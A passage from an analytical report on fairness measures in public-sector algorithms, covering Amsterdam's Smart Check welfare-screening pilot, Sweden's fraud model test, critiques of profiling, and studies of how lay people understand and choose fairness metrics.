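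The researchers tested two fairness rules for the algorithm. One required the share of people who get housing to be at least as high in minority groups as among white people, and the other required the same for the share who stay out of homelessness. Neither rule noticeably reduced the overall benefit. The researchers also proved that an agency generally can't make both shares equal across groups, so officials would have to choose which one to equalize.

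Los Angeles officials have put the algorithm on hold, partly because they expected the public to distrust it. Both fairness rules also set targets by race, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny to them.

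## Amsterdam's check on welfare applications

Amsterdam began work in 2019 on Smart Check, a model for choosing which applications for welfare benefits the city's staff should investigate. A high score could lead to an investigation, whereas in Los Angeles and Allegheny County a high score moves a homeless person closer to housing. Over the next four years Amsterdam picked a fairness measure, found that the model failed it, corrected the model and tried it on real applicants. In November 2023 the alderman for social affairs, a member of the city's executive, ended the project.

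The city gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, so outsiders can follow these steps. The newsroom published its technical analysis as *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint story with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, includes interviews with officials and critics. Privacy law kept the city from sharing individual records, so the newsroom wrote tests for city staff to run and received only totals. In these runs, the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, so small differences in the figures below may mean little.

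### What the city wanted from a model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to the investigations department. Investigators may ask for the applicant's bank statements, call them in for a meeting or visit their home unannounced. Payments can stall in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy. He said the city may have "wrongly harassed people" in such cases.

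The city had tried cruder methods. Until 2007 it sent staff to every applicant's home. It also used a scorecard that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as signs of risk. In a later national scandal over childcare benefits, the authorities used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

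Officials wanted Smart Check to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, find problems in a larger share of those it flagged, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. They also hoped to catch mistakes before the city paid out money it would later reclaim. They estimated that this would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The model would replace only the first review of an application. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry on the model, describes three further steps. One member of staff would check whether a flagged application warranted an investigation, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

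### Fifteen inputs and 3,400 old cases

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The team left out gender, nationality and age, along with postcodes, which can reveal someone's ethnic background. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so staff can see how much each input raised a score. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

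The label recorded whether an application was "investigation-worthy", and the team took it from about 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that staff had applied this label subjectively. The label also covered more than fraud, because an investigation could end with a request to correct the paperwork.

More than half of the training cases had the label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process. The city knew the outcome only for people whom someone had already decided to investigate. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab pointed out that if caseworkers had been too suspicious of one group in the past, the model could learn the same bias.

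### Why the false positive share

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. It considered an investigation without cause harmful and wanted each group to bear that burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought this mainly measured the efficiency of the model's predictions and neglected the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

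The decision tree in openresearch.amsterdam's handbook gives the same answer for a punitive programme when officials are concerned about everyone in a group. The Pulitzer Center attributes the choice to "Amsterdam officials", without naming a person or committee.

Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the first version of the model, from which the outcome for every 1,000 applicants in each group follows:

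| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Missed | 243 | 261 |
| Correctly left alone | 226 | 393 |

The four measures divide these numbers in different ways:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 13.7% | Non-Dutch |
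| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 39.6% | Dutch |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but against Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. An official could have equalised that rate by lowering the threshold for non-Dutch applicants until their flags were wrong as often, but the city would then have investigated even more non-Dutch applicants.

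The measures disagree because the groups' base rates differ, as the incompatibility results predict. In these data, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants carried the label. Rates this high suggest the figures describe people the city had already picked for investigation, so they don't mean Smart Check would have flagged half of all non-Dutch applicants in daily use.

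The false discovery rate also depends heavily on the labels. The two groups' rates would have been equal if 33 of the 354 non-Dutch applicants counted as correctly flagged, fewer than one in ten, had done nothing to warrant a flag. The worry about past caseworkers was that they might have made this kind of mistake. Correcting those 33 labels would also have raised the non-Dutch false positive share from 17.7% to 21%, widening the gap on the city's chosen measure.

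The city's measure also has a weakness. A group with more people who deserve investigation has fewer who can be wrongly flagged, so equal false positive shares can hide unequal risks for people who don't deserve it. If the share had been 13.7% in both groups, non-Dutch applicants who didn't deserve investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for Dutch ones. In daily use the difference would be much smaller. If, say, 9% of one group and 6% of the other deserved investigation, more than nine in ten people in each group would not, and the two measures would nearly agree.

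This leaves out the people the model missed. The city had argued that catching mistakes early protects applicants from debt, which implies that missing a mistake harms them. The first model found 59% of the non-Dutch applications that deserved investigation and 44% of the Dutch ones. Someone who accepts the city's argument could say the model served non-Dutch applicants better.

### Correcting the first model

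The city's analysts ran the first model in May 2022 on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the applications it had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

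The analysts also measured the caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. Caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others.

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained, so it reweighted the training data. Cases labelled worth investigating got less weight if the person had a non-Western nationality and more if they had a Western one. For the other cases, the team did the reverse.

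Suppose the training data contain 100 people from each group, and 60 of the non-Western people carry the label but only 40 of the Western people do. If the 60 are weighted to count as 50, and the 40 are also weighted to count as 50, the label is equally common in both groups. Smart Check still applied the same threshold to everyone, and nationality was not one of its inputs, but other inputs could be correlated with nationality. If people with non-Western nationalities had more addresses on file, for example, the reweighting would make the number of addresses less predictive of who deserved investigation.

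In testing, this made the false positive shares for Western and non-Western nationalities almost equal. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests. These results persuaded Paul de Koning, the consultant who ran the pilot, that the city could continue.

After the correction, the false discovery rates of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants moved further apart. The model also became more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, who had already fared worse than other applicants. The city had not checked its model for bias against parents. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs unavoidable, a stronger claim than the incompatibility results support.

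### The live pilot

The live pilot most likely ran from June to August 2023. Lighthouse Reports, which worked from the pilot's results, gives those dates, and they fit the end date of September 2023 that the city later entered in the Algorithm Register. According to Pulitzer Center, officials had planned to start in March. The register lists April to July, but its entry describes the pilot as still under way, so these may have been planned dates that were later pushed back.

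The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, this time with consequences for the applicants. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and the share of flags that proved justified barely changed. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others.

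Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could compare it only with their earlier record. That comparison is weaker than the one Pulitzer Center describes, in which staff reviewed the same applications as the model.

The register entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, still listed more equal treatment and better selection among the model's advantages.

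### Why the bias came back

A low threshold probably explains the extra investigations. A model that learns from data in which half the cases are positive gives scores that are too high for a population in which few are. Suppose that 7% of ordinary applications deserve investigation, and that they otherwise resemble the training cases. For someone who scores exactly 0.56, the real odds are then

$$\frac{0.56}{0.44} \times \frac{0.07}{0.93} \approx 0.096$$

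or a chance of about 9%. To keep its original meaning, the threshold would have had to rise to about 0.94. The resemblance is a generous assumption, since caseworkers had picked the training cases because they looked suspicious, but the direction of the error is clear. It is odd that the test on the 2021–22 applications didn't expose it.

A higher threshold would have reduced the number of wrong flags, but it wouldn't necessarily have made them fall equally on men and women, or on Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The correction for nationality may have been too strong. The team set the weights to cancel a gap in old data, and if that gap was smaller among 2023 applicants, the same weights would have made the model too likely to flag Dutch nationals. This can't directly explain the bias against women, because nobody had reweighted the data by sex.

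Subjective labels could explain why women and Dutch nationals were wrongly flagged more often in both the pilot and the manual process. In both cases, the city decided which flags were wrong based on its own staff's findings. Staff may have applied a stricter standard before calling a woman's application worth investigating, which would make flags on women's applications count as mistakes more often, regardless of who or what raised them.

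Chance could also explain the gap. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, a 22% gap would clearly exceed what chance produces only if the model had wrongly flagged about 300 people, or nearly one in five. With 100 wrong flags, the gap would mean about 55 women and 45 men, which could easily happen with an unbiased model. The city stopped Smart Check over a bias that more data might have either erased or confirmed. De Koning wanted another 12 months to find out.

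### Who was consulted and who decided

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. All three approved, but the Participation Council did not. The council is a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent welfare clients.

City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with its members twice more. The members persuaded staff to use fewer inputs and to leave out some that could introduce bias, such as age. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It called the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

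Some arithmetic supports that argument. Three percent of 1,600 applications is 48. A model that caught 60% of these and wrongly flagged only 5% of the honest applicants would flag 29 people correctly and 78 wrongly. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud. But an applicant who made a mistake in her paperwork may not need a fraud investigation.

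The council stopped taking part two months before the analysts ran the first model. Its members, the people closest to the applicants, therefore helped choose the inputs but left before there were any error rates to discuss. De Koning doubted that any version of the model would have persuaded them, because they were so afraid of another scandal.

Elected council members had even less influence. The city told them about the project in March 2023, the month it planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, thought the words "algorithm" and "fraud prevention" in one sentence deserved a debate. She concluded that the council was "being informed" and had no vote.

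The city's audit office raised the same problem more generally that autumn. It urged the executive itself to make decisions about the fairness of algorithms, and to discuss with the council how certain the city should be that a model is free of bias. The executive agreed in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter dated 10 October, and promised that high-risk algorithms would come to it for approval. The letter doesn't mention Smart Check, whose live run had already ended.

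In late November 2023 the alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, told the council that he had decided to stop the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024, probably by mistake, because the newsroom's own technical analysis also gives November 2023. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm had shown "enormous bias".

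He was the only person in this story who used public authority to decide whether the model was acceptable. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, by its own estimate, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### A responsible ending, or a return to the old bias

On one reading, the city tested the model as a government should. It set its conditions in advance, measured the results and stopped when the model failed, before it could affect many more people. De Koning had called the approach scientific because the city had not committed to continuing regardless of the results.

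The other reading starts from the caseworkers who replaced the model. The city's own analysis had found that they, like the model, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, said that stopping was "a bit like no decision", since it restored a process with biases of its own. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the manual process discriminated, and said her group had always said so.

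The city's later plans for its caseworkers seem less thorough than the tests it ran on the model. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a draft letter to the council that appears to date from 2024, lists a second person who checks every decision, optional training on prejudice, and a rule against recording applicants' religion or origin. A second person can catch an unreasonable decision, but can't tell from any single file that there is a 20% bias across hundreds of decisions that each look reasonable. The city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and, by mid-2025, had postponed it several times.

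Berkers and Chen are right that the discrimination continued after the city stopped using the model. That doesn't mean the city should have kept the model, which flagged more people and was no better at choosing them. The pilot's most useful result may have been its measurement of the caseworkers, which the city could have repeated every year without a model.

### Sweden's test of its own model

Amsterdam chose a measure that its model could fail. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency wrote a test that was much harder to fail, as Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes. The agency used a model to pick out parents for investigation among those who claimed an allowance for staying home with a sick child. In 2018 a government body that supervises the agency concluded that the model did not ensure equal treatment. The agency rejected this finding and designed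 its own procedure:

1. Compare each group's share of the people the model selects with its share of a random sample. The model passes unless the share has at least doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points.
2. If a group fails, compare its share of the people selected with its share of the correct picks. The model passes unless these differ by more than 10 points.
3. If the group fails again, a unit in the agency's legal department decides whether to use the model anyway.

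The first step allows very large gaps. Women made up 56% of the random sample, so men's share would not have halved until women made up about 78% of the people selected, or about 3.5 women for every man. The second step hardly protects small groups. If a group made up 9% of the people selected and all of them were wrongly picked, its share of the correct picks would be zero, but the model would still pass because the difference would be nine points.

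Lighthouse Reports applied the procedure to 2017 data on 5,082 people the model had selected and 1,047 the agency had chosen at random. Only people with a university degree, whose share had halved, failed the first step, and they passed the second. Yet among people who had made no mistake, women were 1.7 times as likely as men to be flagged, and people with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely as others.

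As with non-Dutch applicants in Amsterdam, whether the model seemed biased against people with a foreign background depended on the measure, because its flags on them were more often correct. Women did worse than men on both the false positive rate and precision, so the model would have seemed biased against them on either measure. The random sample showed that women made no more mistakes than men.

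The agency argued that wrongly selecting someone for investigation is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator makes the final decision. Amsterdam had also left the decision to humans, but it counted the investigation itself as a harm. False positives mattered because of that judgement, which a technical test can't make.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025 with a letter that cites the newsroom's reporting (*Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*). The agency replied in September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY then closed the case without deciding whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

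### The case against profiling welfare applicants

Some critics think a better fairness measure would not have saved Smart Check. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, saw the plan in February 2023 and wrote to officials that it had problems they could not fix. Reweighting by nationality might make the model fair to migrants as a whole but still unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

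The pilot was far too small to rule this out. Dividing applicants by sex, nationality, parenthood and two age bands gives 16 groups. If the groups were equally large, each would have had 100 people in the pilot, and a model that flagged 7% would have flagged seven, which is too few to compare error rates. Berkers replied that caseworkers may have the same layered biases, which are just as hard to find.

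De Zwart also questions whether a city may use records of past behaviour to judge what people will do in future. This concern applies less to Smart Check than to the models in Philadelphia and Durham, because Smart Check assessed existing applications, and an investigator could check whether they were correct.

In *Automating Suspicion* (2026), Amnesty International objects to investigating people because they resemble others who broke a rule, when nothing they have done concretely points to a violation. For example, a bank statement that contradicts an application is evidence about the applicant, whereas three previous addresses only show that she resembles people whose applications had problems. Amnesty considers such profiling inherently discriminatory and wants states to prohibit it in social security, policing and migration, because it regards statistical corrections as inadequate.

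This argument includes the empirical claim that models trained on past social data inevitably target marginalised groups. Smart Check does not fit that claim neatly, because the corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others. But everyone it scored was applying for welfare, so the whole burden fell on people with little money. Comparing groups of applicants could not have revealed that.

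In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2025) argues more generally that fairness measures describe a model, whereas justice depends on the whole system around it, including whether people can get an explanation, appeal a decision and correct faulty data. He argues that bias audits have become a ritual that lets organisations avoid harder questions, such as whether the tool works at all. He also thinks that engineers lack the authority to decide a public agency's values, and that no fairness criterion will last if the public rejects it.

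Amsterdam did better than the companies Narayanan criticizes, because it tested whether the model worked and published much of what it found. His other criticisms still apply. The register entry lists several checks by staff but no way for an applicant to contest a flag. IJmker complained that the city's many protocols had crowded out political questions, such as when profiling is justified and what counts as bias.

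In its letter to the audit office, the city's executive responded to calls for a ban on algorithms by saying that a ban was undesirable and unnecessary, since people are biased too and a well-designed algorithm can be more objective than a caseworker. This is a fair reply to anyone who would simply hand the choice back to caseworkers, but a weaker one to the Participation Council, which objected to the suspicion of applicants as well as to the software.

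The city could choose whom to investigate in other ways. It could investigate everyone, as it did with home visits before 2007, which treats applicants equally but burdens all of them. It could also act only on concrete contradictions in an application, or draw lots. Randomly drawing 7% of applications would come close to equal false positive shares without any reweighting and would show how common mistakes are in each group, but it would find few of them. If 3% of 1,600 applications were fraudulent, investigating 112 at random would turn up three or four. A model's value depends on how many more it would find, and in Amsterdam's pilot the model found no larger a share than caseworkers did.

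De Zwart suggested using the same skills to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied. That would also mean predicting things about people from their records, so he objects less to prediction than to using it against them. Someone picked by mistake would get an unnecessary letter, and the city would mainly have to worry about the eligible people it missed.

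## Studies of explaining fairness measures to people without technical training

Amsterdam's fairness handbook recommends that data scientists show simulated results to officials and to the people a model affects, and discuss the results together. This only helps if people without technical training can understand the measures well enough to disagree about them. Researchers have tested this understanding in several experiments since 2019. Most participants were members of the public who imagined a bank or an employer judging applicants, and none took part as an official with a real budget to divide. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how hard the measures are to understand than of what a prosecutor or a housing department would choose.

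### How well people understand the measures

For *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020), Saha, Schumann and colleagues ran two online surveys about fair decisions, mainly in hiring. In the first, they explained demographic parity to 147 people, who answered an average of 6.2 out of nine questions correctly. In the second, they randomly assigned each of 349 people one of four rules: demographic parity, equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates, or equality on both error rates. After the researchers dropped questions that worked badly, the average score was 53%. Most of the nine questions had only two possible answers, so people could have gotten much of that score by guessing.

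People had the most trouble with equal false negative rates, scoring 11 percentage points lower than on demographic parity after the researchers accounted for education. Several couldn't see why a fair manager would turn down any qualified candidates. This matters for assistive programmes, because equal false negative rates and equal recall are the same rule. The researchers didn't test the positive wording, that qualified men and women should be equally likely to get an offer, so people may have struggled more with the negative wording than with the idea.

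People with a university degree scored 14 points higher than people who had not finished high school. People who understood a rule better tended to like it less. In the first survey, people who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0 correct answers and people who agreed with it averaged 5.5, though the link was much weaker in the second survey. Officials who readily approve a measure in a meeting may not have noticed its trade-offs.

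In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested people on FairAware, a dashboard they had designed with human resources staff. It shows how a system that recommends job vacancies treats different groups. The researchers used synthetic data with built-in biases by age, gender and language fluency. The 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers spent an average of 17 minutes doing tasks with the dashboard online.

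Each of the 70 people picked a characteristic and named the group that fared worst. Forty-two answered correctly, 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong, although only four of these named the wrong group. The dashboard displays the worst-off groups prominently, so people can find one without knowing what the scores mean. On a separate test of understanding, the median score was 40% before the tasks and 43% afterwards. The time people spent predicted whether they found the bias, but their test scores didn't.

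People also judged their own understanding poorly. Those already familiar with fairness measures felt more confident but scored hardly any better, and human resources staff did no better than job seekers. Specialists can make mistakes too. Verheyden and colleagues define the "impact ratio" as a group's rate of recommendations divided by the most favoured group's rate, so a higher ratio is fairer, but later in the paper they write that a high ratio indicates the opposite.

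Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) reported a much better result in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*. Their 18 participants averaged 89 out of 100 on a ten-question quiz about fairness. The quiz was multiple choice, which is easier than answering in your own words, as six of the nine questions in the FairAware test required. But the participants also had more help, because a researcher explained the measures to them in person, in sessions of about 95 minutes. An agency can do something similar by having a data scientist explain the measures in person.

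### What people choose on their own

The quiz was part of the latest of three studies by a group at the University of Glasgow and the technology company Fujitsu. In all three, people with no AI training assess a model that predicts whether loan applicants have good or bad credit. The model learns from a public dataset of 1,000 applicants in Germany.

In the earliest of the three, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, explained eight measures to 18 people and asked each for their top three. EARN stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate. Two people named two measures as joint favourites, so the first choices add up to 20:

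| Measure | What it requires | First choices |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | Equal approval rates among people who are alike in a relevant way, such as employment | 7 |
| Counterfactual fairness | The same prediction if the person's gender, for example, were different | 6 |
| Consistency | The same prediction for similar people | 5 |
| Equal recall | People with good credit are equally likely to be approved in each group | 1 |
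| Equal recall and equal false positive rates | Both error rates are the same in each group | 1 |
| Demographic parity, equal precision, or equal false positive rates alone | Equality between groups on that one measure | 0 |

One person voted for the measure that Los Angeles chose. People mostly wanted the model to compare each applicant with similar applicants, and several said that group measures don't account for individual differences.

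Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, let people decide whom to protect as well as how. They recruited 30 people and analysed the choices of 26. On average, participants wanted to check six of the 20 characteristics in the data, while data scientists who use this dataset typically check age, gender and whether someone is a foreign worker. Fifteen participants included whether the applicant had given a telephone number, which they thought should not affect a loan decision.

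Twenty of the 26 people used different measures for different characteristics. Equal recall was more popular this time, with 20 of the 128 choices. People chose counterfactual fairness 31 times and never chose demographic parity. They made up their own measure 28 times, mostly by combining existing ones.

In the study with the quiz, participants first said in their own words what fairness meant to them, then turned this into criteria that a computer could check. They produced 47 criteria. Fifteen applied a standard measure, eight combined several, and six were new measures of the model's results. The other 18, the largest category, were rules about which information the model could use or how much weight it could give each item, and did not involve error rates.

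Three participants asked for a low false negative rate, a measure the researchers had not shown them. They wanted the model to reject few people with good credit, whatever their group. This idea confused people in the hiring survey, but it seems to come more naturally to those who start from a harm they want to prevent.

Because participants in these studies prefer counterfactual fairness and leaving information out, public consultation may not lead to equal error rates. The counterfactual test in these studies changes one characteristic of a person and keeps everything else the same. Amsterdam's Smart Check didn't use nationality, so it would have passed this test for nationality even though it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others.

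The participants' view can still be reasonable. Someone may object to a bank judging her by her gender even if the error rates are equal for men and women. Data scientists should tell people that ignoring gender and equalizing error rates are separate goals, and that achieving one may not help achieve the other.

### Three groups try to agree

For the second part of the EARN study, Luo and colleagues put the participants into three groups of six, though one group was missing a member on the day. They separated people with similar preferences so that each group would have something to negotiate. The groups had an hour, and any decision had to be unanimous.

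The first group voted to narrow the options and split three to three between counterfactual fairness and conditional statistical parity. One member objected, much as the firefighters in New Haven had, that group measures could give a loan to only one of two people with the same income because of the group she belonged to. Another replied that society also needs fairness between groups. The members agreed to use conditional statistical parity first and to apply the counterfactual test if someone complained.

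In the second group, everyone explained their choice and nobody changed their mind. The group ranked conditional statistical parity first, followed by both individual measures. A few members dominated the third group's debate, and that group ranked counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

All three groups reached agreement by combining popular measures, so supporters of the two leading ones didn't have to give way. A few people lost their first choice, including the one person who had put equal recall first. The groups could combine measures because the exercise had no budget. An agency with 100 places has to draw up one list, and if two measures would put different people on it, the agency can't decide who gets a place by adopting both. The experiment shows that lay people can seriously discuss measures in an hour, but not that they can settle a conflict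 in which one group loses places.

A 2021 study by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues used the scenario closest to a public agency's work, asking people about a model for predicting child maltreatment. According to Luo and colleagues, those participants disagreed too, with some preferring equal error rates and others equal selection rates.

### Whether the explanation steers the choice

How data scientists present a measure could easily affect people's choices. On a very short list, for example, a gap between groups that looks large in recall nearly disappears in false negative rates. But none of these experiments tested whether people choose differently when the same measure is explained in another way. Saha and colleagues varied the rule and deliberately kept the style of explanation the same.

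In the study where people wrote their own criteria, feedback from the pilot suggested that seeing the standard measures first helped people understand without influencing what they wrote. This is weak evidence, because people may not notice what influences them. In the main study, 23 of the 47 criteria used the standard measures, alone or in combination, but everyone had seen those measures first, so we can't tell whether seeing them influenced what people wrote.

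The options people are given probably also affect what they choose. In the EARN study, people could choose only among measures of the model's results. Once the software also let them write rules about what information the model could use, those rules became the largest category. In *I think this is fair*, Luo and colleagues left four people out of the main analysis because they thought about fairness in terms of what information the model could use. An agency that asks people to choose only among error rates may not find out that they have other concerns.

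The question about tolerance may also have led people to give strict answers. Researchers in the same study asked for the "maximum level of unfairness you are willing to accept" as a percentage, and few people would volunteer to accept a lot of unfairness. For equal error rates between foreign workers and others, the average answer was 3.2%, while the 80% rule allows a gap of about 20%. The researchers also had not told participants how many good loans a stricter limit would prevent. Participants might have relaxed their limits after seeing the consequences, as Philadelphia's leaders did with their cost ratio.

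Such strict limits would also be hard to check, because the model's test data covered 200 applicants. In a group of 50 people, one changed decision moves a rate by two percentage points, so a gap of three points could easily be due to chance.

### Who decides in Dutch public projects

*Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues, 2024) examines how people make these choices in government. The researchers interviewed 11 people who had worked on algorithms for the Dutch public sector, ten in social security and one in education. One of the researchers was Sennay Ghebreab, who had warned that Smart Check could learn caseworkers' bias.

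Developers usually made the decision by default. One said that the team defined its measures with the municipality, but that two developers made the final selection. A manager said that managers "rely on the technical teams' judgment" on error rates and bias. Ministries often requested or paid for a model and then had little to do with it. In some projects it was unclear who had the final say.

Developers couldn't get a clear answer about how staff would use the results, and one said that nobody on the team monitored what municipalities did with them. Officials and caseworkers often didn't understand how uncertain the predictions were. An adviser said it was hard to explain a "true positive" in fraud detection, which might be a person who had committed fraud or one who had been unable to fill in the forms properly. A developer can't tell from the data which it is, and an official who doesn't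 know about the ambiguity won't think to ask. Another manager, though an expert, admitted to sometimes not understanding the bias analysis.

The researchers also counted how often interviewees mentioned each role. Developers came up 189 times, the people who would use the model 107 times, policy-makers 92 times and the people it would affect, mostly citizens, 22 times. These counts are a rough guide, because they include complaints that somebody was missing. The interviewees were five managers, three developers and three advisers, so the study doesn't include the policy-makers' own account of why they left so much to others.

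Citizens were mostly absent, and some interviewees had found consulting them frustrating. One recalled that citizens had rejected a municipality's model with "a general no to technology" when the team wanted a more specific response. Amsterdam's Participation Council also rejected a whole model, but gave reasons. An agency that waits to consult people until it is choosing between measures has no good way to handle an objection to the model itself.

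In the United States, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) worked on this earlier stage. They worked with prospective users to develop the *Situate AI Guidebook*, a toolkit for early discussions of public-sector AI proposals among the different groups involved. At that point an agency can discuss whom the programme is for and whether being selected would help or harm them. The agency usually has no error rates yet, so officials would need to meet again once the data scientists can show them actual lists.

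### What to bring to the meeting

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, has published a workbook for civil servants that officials could use when they meet with data scientists to choose a fairness measure. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) lists six definitions of fairness in reasonably plain language. Leslie and colleagues warn that some of these conflict and say that the best choice depends on the case.

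In one exercise, small groups choose fairness measures for a fictional tool that helps family doctors diagnose skin conditions. The tool performs equally well across ethnic groups but misses more cases among patients with darker skin, even within the same ethnic group. Its developers have therefore decided to compare skin tones instead. The participants discuss what each measure would mean for patients, agree on one or more, and record their choice in a "fairness position statement". The case is well chosen because no measure would have revealed the problem while the developers were comparing ethnic groups.

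Plain language can leave out what a measure divides by, which is its most important part. The workbook describes equal recall in a diagnostic tool as "the same rate of correct diagnoses" for each group. Readers could take this to mean that the same share of each group's diagnoses is correct, which is equal precision. Counting people avoids the confusion, for example by asking how many of every 100 patients with skin cancer the tool finds in each group.

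Officials also need to see what each option costs. For the invented programme with 100 places, data scientists could bring this menu:

| Option | People in need reached in A, out of 200 | People in need reached in B, out of 100 | Total reached | Places needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 60 | 15 | 75 | 100 |
| Equal recall, same budget | 46 | 23 | 69 | 100 |
| Equal recall, longer list | 60 | 30 | 90 | 145 |

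The last option keeps everyone on the first list and adds the next 45 people in group B, assuming that 15 of them are in need. The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office received a similar set of options.

The data scientists can use this table to ask questions that require no statistics. Should two people who need help have the same chance of getting it, whichever group they belong to? Is an equal chance worth reaching six fewer people in total? Could the agency pay for 45 more places? They should describe the trade-off from both sides, because an official who hears that 14 people in A lose help so that eight in B can gain it may answer differently from one who hears that people in B had half the chance to begin with.

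There is little direct evidence that any of this improves decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, helped test the workbook's activities, but there appears to be no published experiment on whether civil servants choose better after using them. The software in the EARN study showed people as counts and pictures, but the researchers didn't compare it with a version that used only percentages. Six participants praised its visual explanations, and eight found the tool mentally demanding. None of the experiments tested a menu with costs, which an official with a fixed budget would probably need most.

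Verheyden and colleagues suggest adding short checks of understanding to the process and giving more weight to the opinions of people who pass. The checks are a good idea, but weighting opinions by them would be hard to defend in a public programme. Education strongly predicted scores in the hiring survey, so the people with the least schooling, who may be the most likely to need the programme, would lose influence. Elected officials would also keep their authority even if they scored badly. A data scientist could instead use the checks to find out what to explain again, for example by asking everyone which of two lists gives a person in need in group B the better chance.
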